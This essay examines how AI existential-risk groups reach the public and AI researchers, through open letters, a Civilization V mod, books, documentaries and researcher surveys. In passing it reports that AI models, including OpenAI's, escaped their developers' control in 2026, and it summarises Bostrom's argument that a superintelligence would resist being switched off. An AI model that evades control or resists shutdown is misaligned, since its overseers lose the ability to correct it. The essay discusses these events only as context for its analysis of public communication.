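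The first 1,200 or so signatories of the statement included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

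thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the careful wording for this success. The organisers separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and didn't spell out the threat to human survival. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

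thezvi also quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask of how many employees had signed by the first evening. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. Those figures cover all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, so they don't show what share of the researchers agreed.

Two texts with stronger demands followed that autumn. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Hinton, Bengio and others published one of them, a paper calling for more openness about how far AI companies have automated their own research, and for international agreements to prevent destabilising uses of AI. They warned that people could lose control of AI and even die out, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026), a Greek news report. Those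 from companies took part in a personal capacity.

In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked developers to keep AI models with hacking skills off the internet by default. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that they also wanted an international body to set containment standards and record failures. The US government seems unlikely to support such measures, since Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI.

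### Do mild texts attract more researchers?

| Text | Length in words | Request | Signatures | Heads of leading AI labs who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, 2015 | about 450 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | 11,251 | DeepMind, Facebook's AI lab |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | about 600 | Six-month halt to the largest training runs | 31,810 | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 | Treat the risk as a global priority | over 350 at launch | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
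| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 | Prohibition until conditions are met | 134,015 | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | about 150 | Tools for slowing down later | 1,324 | Anthropic |

The texts that made the greatest demands collected the most signatures, but those that asked for less did better with people who build AI. The two texts of 2023 offer the most useful comparison because they appeared only about two months apart. The heads of three leading labs did not sign the pause letter, but they later signed a one-sentence statement that was much more frightening and asked nothing of them. The demand probably deterred them, rather than the alarming language. ControlAI likewise found that British legislators would sign a statement containing the word "extinction" if the request was modest.

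The pattern is much weaker for university researchers. Bengio and Russell signed all four FLI and CAIS texts, and the 463 experts who signed in October 2026 asked developers to change their practices immediately. A professor who signs a call for a pause gives up less than an executive does, because the professor is mostly asking other people to stop, while the executive is promising to hold back a product.

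The texts differ in more than their wording. Only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and they signed it a week after an alarming security breach. CAIS sought signatures from scientists in 2023, while FLI sought them from celebrities in 2025. AI had also become far more capable by 2026. To isolate the effect of the wording, an organiser would have to randomly assign researchers different versions, and none seems to have tried.

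Repeated signatures from the same person also carry less weight. By late 2026 it was no surprise that Bengio had signed another warning, but a signature from Meta's chief scientist was news. A mild statement that wins over someone new may therefore do more for a group's credibility with its peers than a strong one signed by the usual people.

### Withdrawals and professional costs

Some press reports in 2023 said that signatories had backed out of the pause letter, but the well-known examples are people who hedged. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the letter imperfect but right in spirit. When the six months ran out, he, Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were still issuing statements through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI acknowledged that some people denied having signed, which the false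 signatures would explain.

No signatory of the four FLI and CAIS texts appears to have reported losing a job or a grant for signing. Employees of AI companies have more reason to be careful. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for the right to criticise their companies over safety. Six withheld their names, and the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, according to The Hill. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and 267 of them, almost a quarter, had withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may just have wanted privacy.

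People who expect signing to harm them may not sign at all, so a list of signatories will tend to hide that harm. Hinton was still at Google in March 2023 and didn't sign the pause letter. He resigned that spring, signed the extinction statement a few weeks later, and explained that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google while he worked there.

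## Books, games, films and press coverage for the general public

A signed statement leaves out the reasons for its warning. Research groups have tried to explain those reasons through books, interviews and documentaries, and CSER also tried a video game in January 2018.

### Superintelligence in Civilization V

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a free modification, or mod, for Civilization V, a strategy game in which players lead rival nations from the ancient world to the near future. One way to win the original game is to be the first to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaced the spaceship with superintelligence. CSER researcher Shahar Avin managed the project, and Shai Shapira wrote the mod. In its announcement, CSER praised games as a way to bring a complex message to a wide audience, and noted that the Civilization series already dealt with nuclear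 war and global warming.

In an interview for The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, Avin also said that CSER wanted to interest people with the right skills in AI safety, enlarge the field and test its own ideas.

In the modified game, players build AI research labs, which bring them closer to victory. Each one also adds to a shared counter called "AI risk". If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and all the players lose. Safety labs slow the counter, and players can pay small neighbouring states to build them too. But the technology for AI research arrives well before the technology for making it safe. Everybody shares the risk while only one player can win, so each has a reason to let the others pay for safety. Avin was surprised by how much war mattered. A player caught between two aggressive neighbours has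 little left to spend on safety.

The game didn't always create that tension. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* was so far ahead of the other nations when AI appeared that there was no need to take risks, though a harder setting might have changed that. The mod explained why AI might be dangerous in the game's built-in encyclopedia, which the reviewer noticed only after finishing. Because the review explained the problem with an example from Nate Soares, its readers may have learned more about alignment than many players did. In the example, a machine told to fill a cauldron can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps using spare resources to become slightly more certain.

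Mike Cook, an AI researcher known for Angelina, a program that designs games, criticized the mod in a blog post called "Scientific Victory". A discussion on the website MetaFilter, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), quotes the post at length. Cook objected that rogue AI always takes over in the game unless players prevent it, when it should only have a chance of doing so. He thought this would be acceptable from a hobbyist, but that Cambridge's name made the mod a publicity tool with academic endorsement. Players prevent the takeover by building safety labs, which Cook assumed CSER had modelled on itself. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that he thought the mod felt like "a branding activity for the lab".

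The reviewer disliked the fixed threshold for a different reason. Players can watch the counter and stop at 799, whereas real developers don't know when AI will become dangerous. A hidden, random threshold would have addressed both complaints, but players could then lose a ten-hour game without warning, which few people would enjoy.

Larks had worried about this kind of reaction. In the 2017 charity review, Larks was pessimistic about an unnamed publicity project at CSER, and a year later confirmed that it was this game, adding that the media attention had seemed less bad than expected. Cook's post is only one example of a group losing some of an AI researcher's respect through popular outreach. Cook objected to the game's message and to CSER's motives for making it, so a more careful game might have avoided most of these objections.

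### Two bestsellers

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached influential readers. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might soon far exceed human ability, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Within weeks of publication, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it.

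Computer scientists were divided over Bostrom's book. Stuart Russell endorsed it on its cover. Ernest Davis of New York University thought Bostrom had assumed too easily that a large gain in intelligence brings a similar gain in power. Davis also thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable ethics, and suggested telling it to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Soares would reply that a machine can understand such an instruction without caring about it. But Davis took the book seriously enough to review it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field, which gave it a kind of credibility among peers that a video game was unlikely to earn.

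Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was also a bestseller. Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, but he runs an organisation that campaigns for much the same cause. Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, attacked it in an Atlantic article titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objected to the argument, shared by Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom, that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. El Louadi, who teaches at a management school in Tunis, was writing in November 2025, so any argument based on what AI systems had failed to do by then is now much weaker.

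In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom devoted a chapter to whether doom is the default outcome and was reluctant to answer with a firm yes. Yudkowsky and Soares gave their answer in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because they claim near certainty, a scientist who doubts one step of their argument has a reason to reject the conclusion, while the same doubt would only lower Bostrom's estimate. MIRI accepted this risk when it decided not to be diplomatic about its views.

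### Documentaries in 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Daniel Roher, who co-directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. According to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), a producer first sent more than 80 emails to people in the industry and got six replies. The film-makers eventually interviewed over 40 people, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

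Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. It fell well short in cinemas, earning about $1.3 million, which suggests a little over 100,000 tickets, whereas Al Gore's film took about $24 million in the United States alone. In September *The AI Doc* came to Netflix and other services. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Harris co-founded that campaigns on the harms of technology, pointed out in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. The number who watched it is certainly much smaller.

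Critics liked *The AI Doc* more as an introduction than as an explanation. LiFO's Greek report *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες* says the New York Times found the film often interesting but thought it left the subject more confused than before. Variety found it frightening but necessary. A critic for The Verge complained that many of AI's supporters and opponents sound like "fantastical ad copy".

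TheWrap's critic found Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which played at the Tribeca festival in June, both enlightening and anxiety-provoking. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance the day before *The AI Doc*, focused on eugenics' influence on Silicon Valley. Someone who watched several of that year's AI documentaries would have heard quite different accounts of what to fear.

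### What one talk, headline or article does to belief

The best record of how people respond to the Yudkowsky and Soares book comes from a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience, before and after the event, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both times.

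The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because respondents had to choose one of seven broad ranges. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer twice. Prior knowledge made a large difference:

| How much respondents had heard about AI risk | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
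| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Still, the table is a reason to doubt that a talk that works on the public will also work on AI researchers.

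Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the respondents agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has used the same before-and-after method on press coverage. In 2023 it showed American and Dutch participants news articles or videos about AI and extinction. Awareness rose, especially among women and people with a bachelor's degree. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, which is weak evidence against the concern that warnings make people favour military control. The Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a follow-up with more articles and videos, in which participants also rated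 their concern from 0 to 10. These surveys show that people absorb the message, but participants who have just watched such a video can easily guess what answer the researchers expect.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had a stronger design because it compared groups that saw different messages. It tested the complaint, which Timnit Gebru and others had made about the pause letter, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits.

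In Emma Hoes's experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more. Hoes is very unlikely to have wanted to help the existential-risk groups, since *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom".

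This is good evidence that worrying about one thing doesn't make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and funders, because an hour of debate or a research grant spent on one subject is not available for another. Fabrizio Gilardi, quoted by the University of Zurich, argued that public debate should not be "either-or".

Extinction may be a poor subject for campaigners who want people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that existential-risk messages have not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for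 the Seismic Foundation, which specialises in public communication about AI.

That may well be right about mobilisation, but the best message also depends on the campaign's goal. Someone who joins because of job losses may be satisfied with retraining schemes and a tax on automation, neither of which does anything to stop superintelligence. ControlAI refuses to support a moratorium on data centres for a similar reason. Since the Zurich experiments suggest that worry about extinction doesn't reduce worry about nearer harms, a group with enough money could use both messages.

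### Agreement and salience

Survey respondents readily agree with statements about AI risk. Kestin and Soares note that in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. A 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates used the same wording, but only about 40% agreed. In October 2025, FLI published its superintelligence statement along with a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. A Pew Research Center survey that year found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned.

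These polls measure what people say when asked about the subject, but not its salience, meaning how readily they think of it unprompted. A voter who agrees that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority may never think about it again.

The Existential Risk Observatory comes closer to measuring salience by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, in a question that doesn't mention AI. It counts answers such as "robots" as naming AI, but not "technology". Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026.

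Each survey used about 300 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They aren't a representative sample of the country, and the Observatory warns against taking the 34% literally. The trend is more trustworthy, because each survey's margin of error is about five points either way, so a rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be chance alone.

The share rose fastest just after the launch of ChatGPT and during 2026, when AI models escaped their developers' control and the press covered it heavily. It rose by only three points between April 2023 and April 2024, a year that included the extinction statement and a great deal of campaigning. Events therefore probably did more than any book or film to make people associate extinction with AI. Outreach may still have helped people interpret those events, since someone who has already heard that AI could escape its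 developers' control will understand a report of an escape differently.

The figures also show that as people began using AI for work and children's parties, more of them named it as an extinction risk. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's introduction to an interview with Soares, gives the common but contrary impression that the public worried about extinction around 2023 and then moved on to these everyday uses.

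### Do warnings speed up AI?

A warning that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity also advertises AI's potential power. Some readers will decide to work on safety, and others will decide to build powerful AI or invest in it. CSER's game had the same problem on a small scale, because players won by developing superintelligence.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from the founders of AI companies. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he praised Bostrom's book. That May, in an email to Musk that later became public through litigation, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and thought it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists OpenAI's founding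 as a sign that AI safety was becoming mainstream, though the company later released ChatGPT and set off the race that safety campaigners now want to stop.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind to get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a fierce critic, but the claim about DeepMind has some support, because its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Like Altman in 2015, Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, want cautious people to be among those who build powerful AI if it is coming anyway.

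Warnings helped to create at least two leading AI companies. How much they sped up AI overall is much less clear. Neural networks began to beat older methods decisively in 2012, and Google bought Hinton's start-up the next year. It bought DeepMind in January 2014, six months before *Superintelligence* came out. Google and its rivals had strong commercial reasons to continue regardless of what philosophers wrote. OpenAI probably brought the race forward by months or a few years, since Google had built chatbots but was slow to release them.

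The argument is also mostly about a few dozen wealthy or technically gifted people who heard the warning between about 2010 and 2015, when hardly anyone else took advanced AI seriously. It is a weak objection to a Netflix documentary in 2026. Investors already know about AI, and a teenager who wants to build it doesn't need a film to learn that it might be powerful. If anything, the history is a reason to be careful about private dinners with billionaires, which is almost the opposite of Larks's advice to avoid the general public.

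Companies and countries race because each fears losing to the others. In an interview with Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris argued that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each competitor's fear of losing to a rival. This can happen only if competitors share the fear. A company that fears superintelligence but thinks its rivals don't will race harder, as OpenAI's founders did with Google, but one that knows its rivals are also afraid can propose a joint slowdown and expect them to respond. The employees' statement of July 2026 was a step in that direction, but the companies were still racing months later.

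### Skynet

The press often illustrates warnings about AI with science fiction. GameWatcher covered CSER's mod in *Cambridge researchers create Skynet within Civilization V* (2018), and Kotaku Australia described the game as "a race to stop Skynet". Skynet is the military computer in the Terminator films that turns on its makers and sends robots to kill the survivors.

Comparing the argument to science fiction films misrepresents it. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly expect a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal people didn't intend, even if it hates no one. The comparison also makes the researchers look as if they got their ideas from films. Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" suggests that even academics who study the subject carefully still make the association.

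Avin knew that the game might feed such fears. He responded in MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* that players see both the risk and the tools for reducing it. That is a reasonable defence of the game, but it doesn't apply to the many people who read only the headline.

A better reply is that the articles were often more accurate than their headlines. Kotaku Australia explained what the safety labs were for and quoted Avin on how wars use up the resources needed to manage AI risk. Research groups also can't prevent comparisons to *The Terminator* by keeping quiet, since the film came out in 1984, long before any of them existed. They can avoid encouraging the comparison, though, and a game in which a rogue AI suddenly wipes out humanity was bound to encourage it. The comparison is also less of an insult than it was in 2018,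 because OpenAI's models have since escaped from a test.

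## What AI researchers think of the risk and which arguments persuade them

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man did AI research, but AI researchers saw the headlines like everyone else. If Larks was right about publicity, they should have started to turn against the subject of AI risk at about this time.

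### The reaction of 2014 to 2016

Some researchers were annoyed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that AI was a tool and not a threat. Andrew Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In September 2016, a panel of researchers assembled by Stanford University rejected the wilder predictions in the popular press and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

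Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows, who are among the most eminent people in the field, a question for him about when superintelligence, as Nick Bostrom defined it, would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

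Allan Dafoe, who studied the politics of AI, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an early date, and three-quarters of the fellows had said superintelligence would arrive eventually. Dafoe and Russell were right, so the poll is poor evidence about risk in either direction.

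Etzioni printed comments alongside the figures, and they are more useful here. One anonymous fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and felt tempted to compare him to Donald Trump. Bostrom had clearly lost credibility with this peer, although the fellow may have been reacting to his book rather than to the newspapers.

Etzioni also distrusted an older survey that Bostrom had relied on. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before most of the publicity. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied, and on average these respondents put an 18% chance on human-level AI leading to an existential catastrophe. But about two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, where the idea already had a following. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI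 researchers gave an average of only 8%. The survey is therefore an unreliable baseline for the wider field.

Safety research gained ground during these years despite the irritation. In June 2016 six researchers, including Dario Amodei, who was then at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. They wrote that nobody needed to invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents, which suggests that they saw the popular version of the argument as a handicap. The paper was very close to what Larks recommended a year later, and it became one of the most cited in the field.

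### Surveys of conference authors

The best record of what the wider field thinks is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the group surveyed people who had published at leading conferences, and it kept most of the questions the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with the earlier ones. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar survey from 2019.

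| Year | People who answered | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 47% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | — | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years. Such an outcome means something like human extinction, once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Support for safety research rose a great deal between 2016 and 2019 and then levelled off.

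Zhang and colleagues warned that the 68% of their respondents who wanted AI safety prioritized more might partly reflect their new, broader definition of it, which included making systems more robust and trustworthy. In 2023, AI Impacts gave some respondents the 2016 definition and others a version that also mentioned bias, and the two groups answered almost identically. About 70% wanted more priority for safety even under the 2016 definition, so most of the rise was probably real.

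Estimates varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2023, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. Yet 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. Campaigners can fairly cite these results to say that many AI researchers see a real chance of extinction, but not that most researchers expect it.

The 5% is not a reliable measurement of the risk itself. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question. The AI Impacts figures are more useful for tracking opinion over time, because any distortion from the wording should be similar each year.

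### The year of the open letters

AI Impacts ran one survey in the summer of 2022 and the next in October 2023. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all came out in the fourteen months between them, so this period is the closest thing to a natural test of Larks's warning.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
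| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Mean chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The table is weak evidence of a backlash against the letters. The first two rows look like one, and the fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be chance, given the sample sizes. But the researchers also became slightly less inclined to predict extremely good outcomes, which a reaction against alarmists would not be expected to cause. Answers to AI Impacts' direct questions about extinction hardly changed, although a backlash should have affected those most.

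The last two rows also show how rough the numbers are. Extinction through losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction AI could cause, so it can't be the more likely of the two. But when AI Impacts randomly assigned these questions to different people, those asked about losing control gave the higher figure, so campaigners who want a more frightening number can get one by choosing which question to cite.

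The publicity of 2023 seems to have had little net effect on conference authors' views. Support for giving safety research more priority rose by one point.

### What researchers worry about unprompted

A survey from University College London appears to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 replies from 99,516 researchers invited in the summer of 2024, all of whom had published AI papers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

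In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the survey suggests they aren't. The data don't go that far, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The survey team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, along with smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use. Merging other categories would raise their totals too, and nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of bad or careless use. Extinction is therefore a minority worry however one counts, but the 3% for existential risk alone is the lowest reasonable figure.

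The two surveys are consistent if researchers, like voters, take the risk seriously when asked but seldom bring it up themselves. Many of a research group's peers may therefore find its concern credible, while few treat it as a priority. If a minister asks leading researchers whether extinction is possible, they will often say yes, but they will usually name something else when asked what to work on first.

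Each team criticises the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own. The UCL paper gives 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell had ignored such survey invitations and suspected that other busy senior people do the same.

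AI Impacts has good evidence against the suspicion that its results were inflated because worried people were more likely to respond. It offered respondents $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%.

### Polls and panels since 2023

No published survey as large has repeated the AI Impacts questions since 2023. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. This is a serious gap because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023 and the campaigns have grown.

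The Forecasting Research Institute has instead questioned the same panel of AI experts, successful forecasters and members of the public repeatedly since the summer of 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this design lets researchers see individuals change their minds. In an ordinary series of surveys, the average can shift merely because different people answered.

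According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on the panel initially saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, though a reader objected that this misdescribed the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) announced the first repeat of a question from the opening round. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, calls the panel the best attempt at forecasting AI's effects and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

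In the most recent poll, a small one from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than half wanted to either slow it or stop it altogether, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress.

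The two questions differ, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is about ten points. Still, the escape of OpenAI's models that July and the resignations that followed could explain a change in this direction. In the same poll, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

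### Why outreach gets neither the credit nor the blame

The research groups can't claim credit for the rise in support for safety research, because AI changed at the same time. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved only one year earlier, to 2060, but in 2023 it moved to 2047. The people who read the pause letter in March 2023 had also just tried GPT-4, and no survey can separate the effect of the letter from that of GPT-4.

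Because of the same problem, the data can neither show nor rule out that the groups are to blame. Someone who agrees with Larks could argue that researchers should have become more worried when they suddenly expected powerful AI thirteen years sooner, and that irritation with the letters cancelled this out.

The population of researchers also changed. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which breaks down the 2022 answers, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried than their seniors. A field that recruits thousands of students every year can therefore become more worried even if nobody changes their mind. If existential-risk groups lost credibility with senior researchers, whom governments are most likely to consult, the average might not show it.

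To isolate the effect of outreach, researchers have to control who sees it. Two small persuasion studies have tried to do this with reading material.

### What 28 conference authors liked to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 researchers each read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They picked the researchers at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences.

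The researchers' favourite was part of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an essay by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman came next. Pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle, followed by a talk by Paul Christiano. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last. Cotra and Carlsmith are popular among people who already worry about existential risk, so the groups may have been recommending the wrong texts.

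The researchers repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk, and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to hear from other AI researchers, and they wanted realism and experiments instead of speculation.

ML researchers seem willing to tolerate some speculation, since their favourite reading defends it. In it, Steinhardt argues that larger AI systems often behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones, and that engineers should therefore take philosophers' thought experiments more seriously. The researchers liked this argument coming from a colleague who started from systems they knew. The colleague's status alone isn't enough, since Russell wrote the field's standard textbook and his reading still ranked in the middle.

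Gates and Burns measured whether researchers liked the texts, not whether the texts changed their minds. One reader of the study noticed that the least popular texts were the most direct about extinction. A gentle introduction may persuade more researchers but lead them to work on problems that have little to do with extinction. The researchers also read the texts in a set order, so the early ones could have affected their opinions of the later ones. With 28 participants, the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the middle.

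### Four readings that changed little

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading a short text changed people's views on AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of them authors at a leading conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and then rated the statements again.

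In the first round of answers, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. These respondents are not hostile to safety research, but they might well distrust people who publicise the risks through books such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

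The four texts were very different:

- an excerpt in which Russell explains the fear that a machine will pursue the wrong goal
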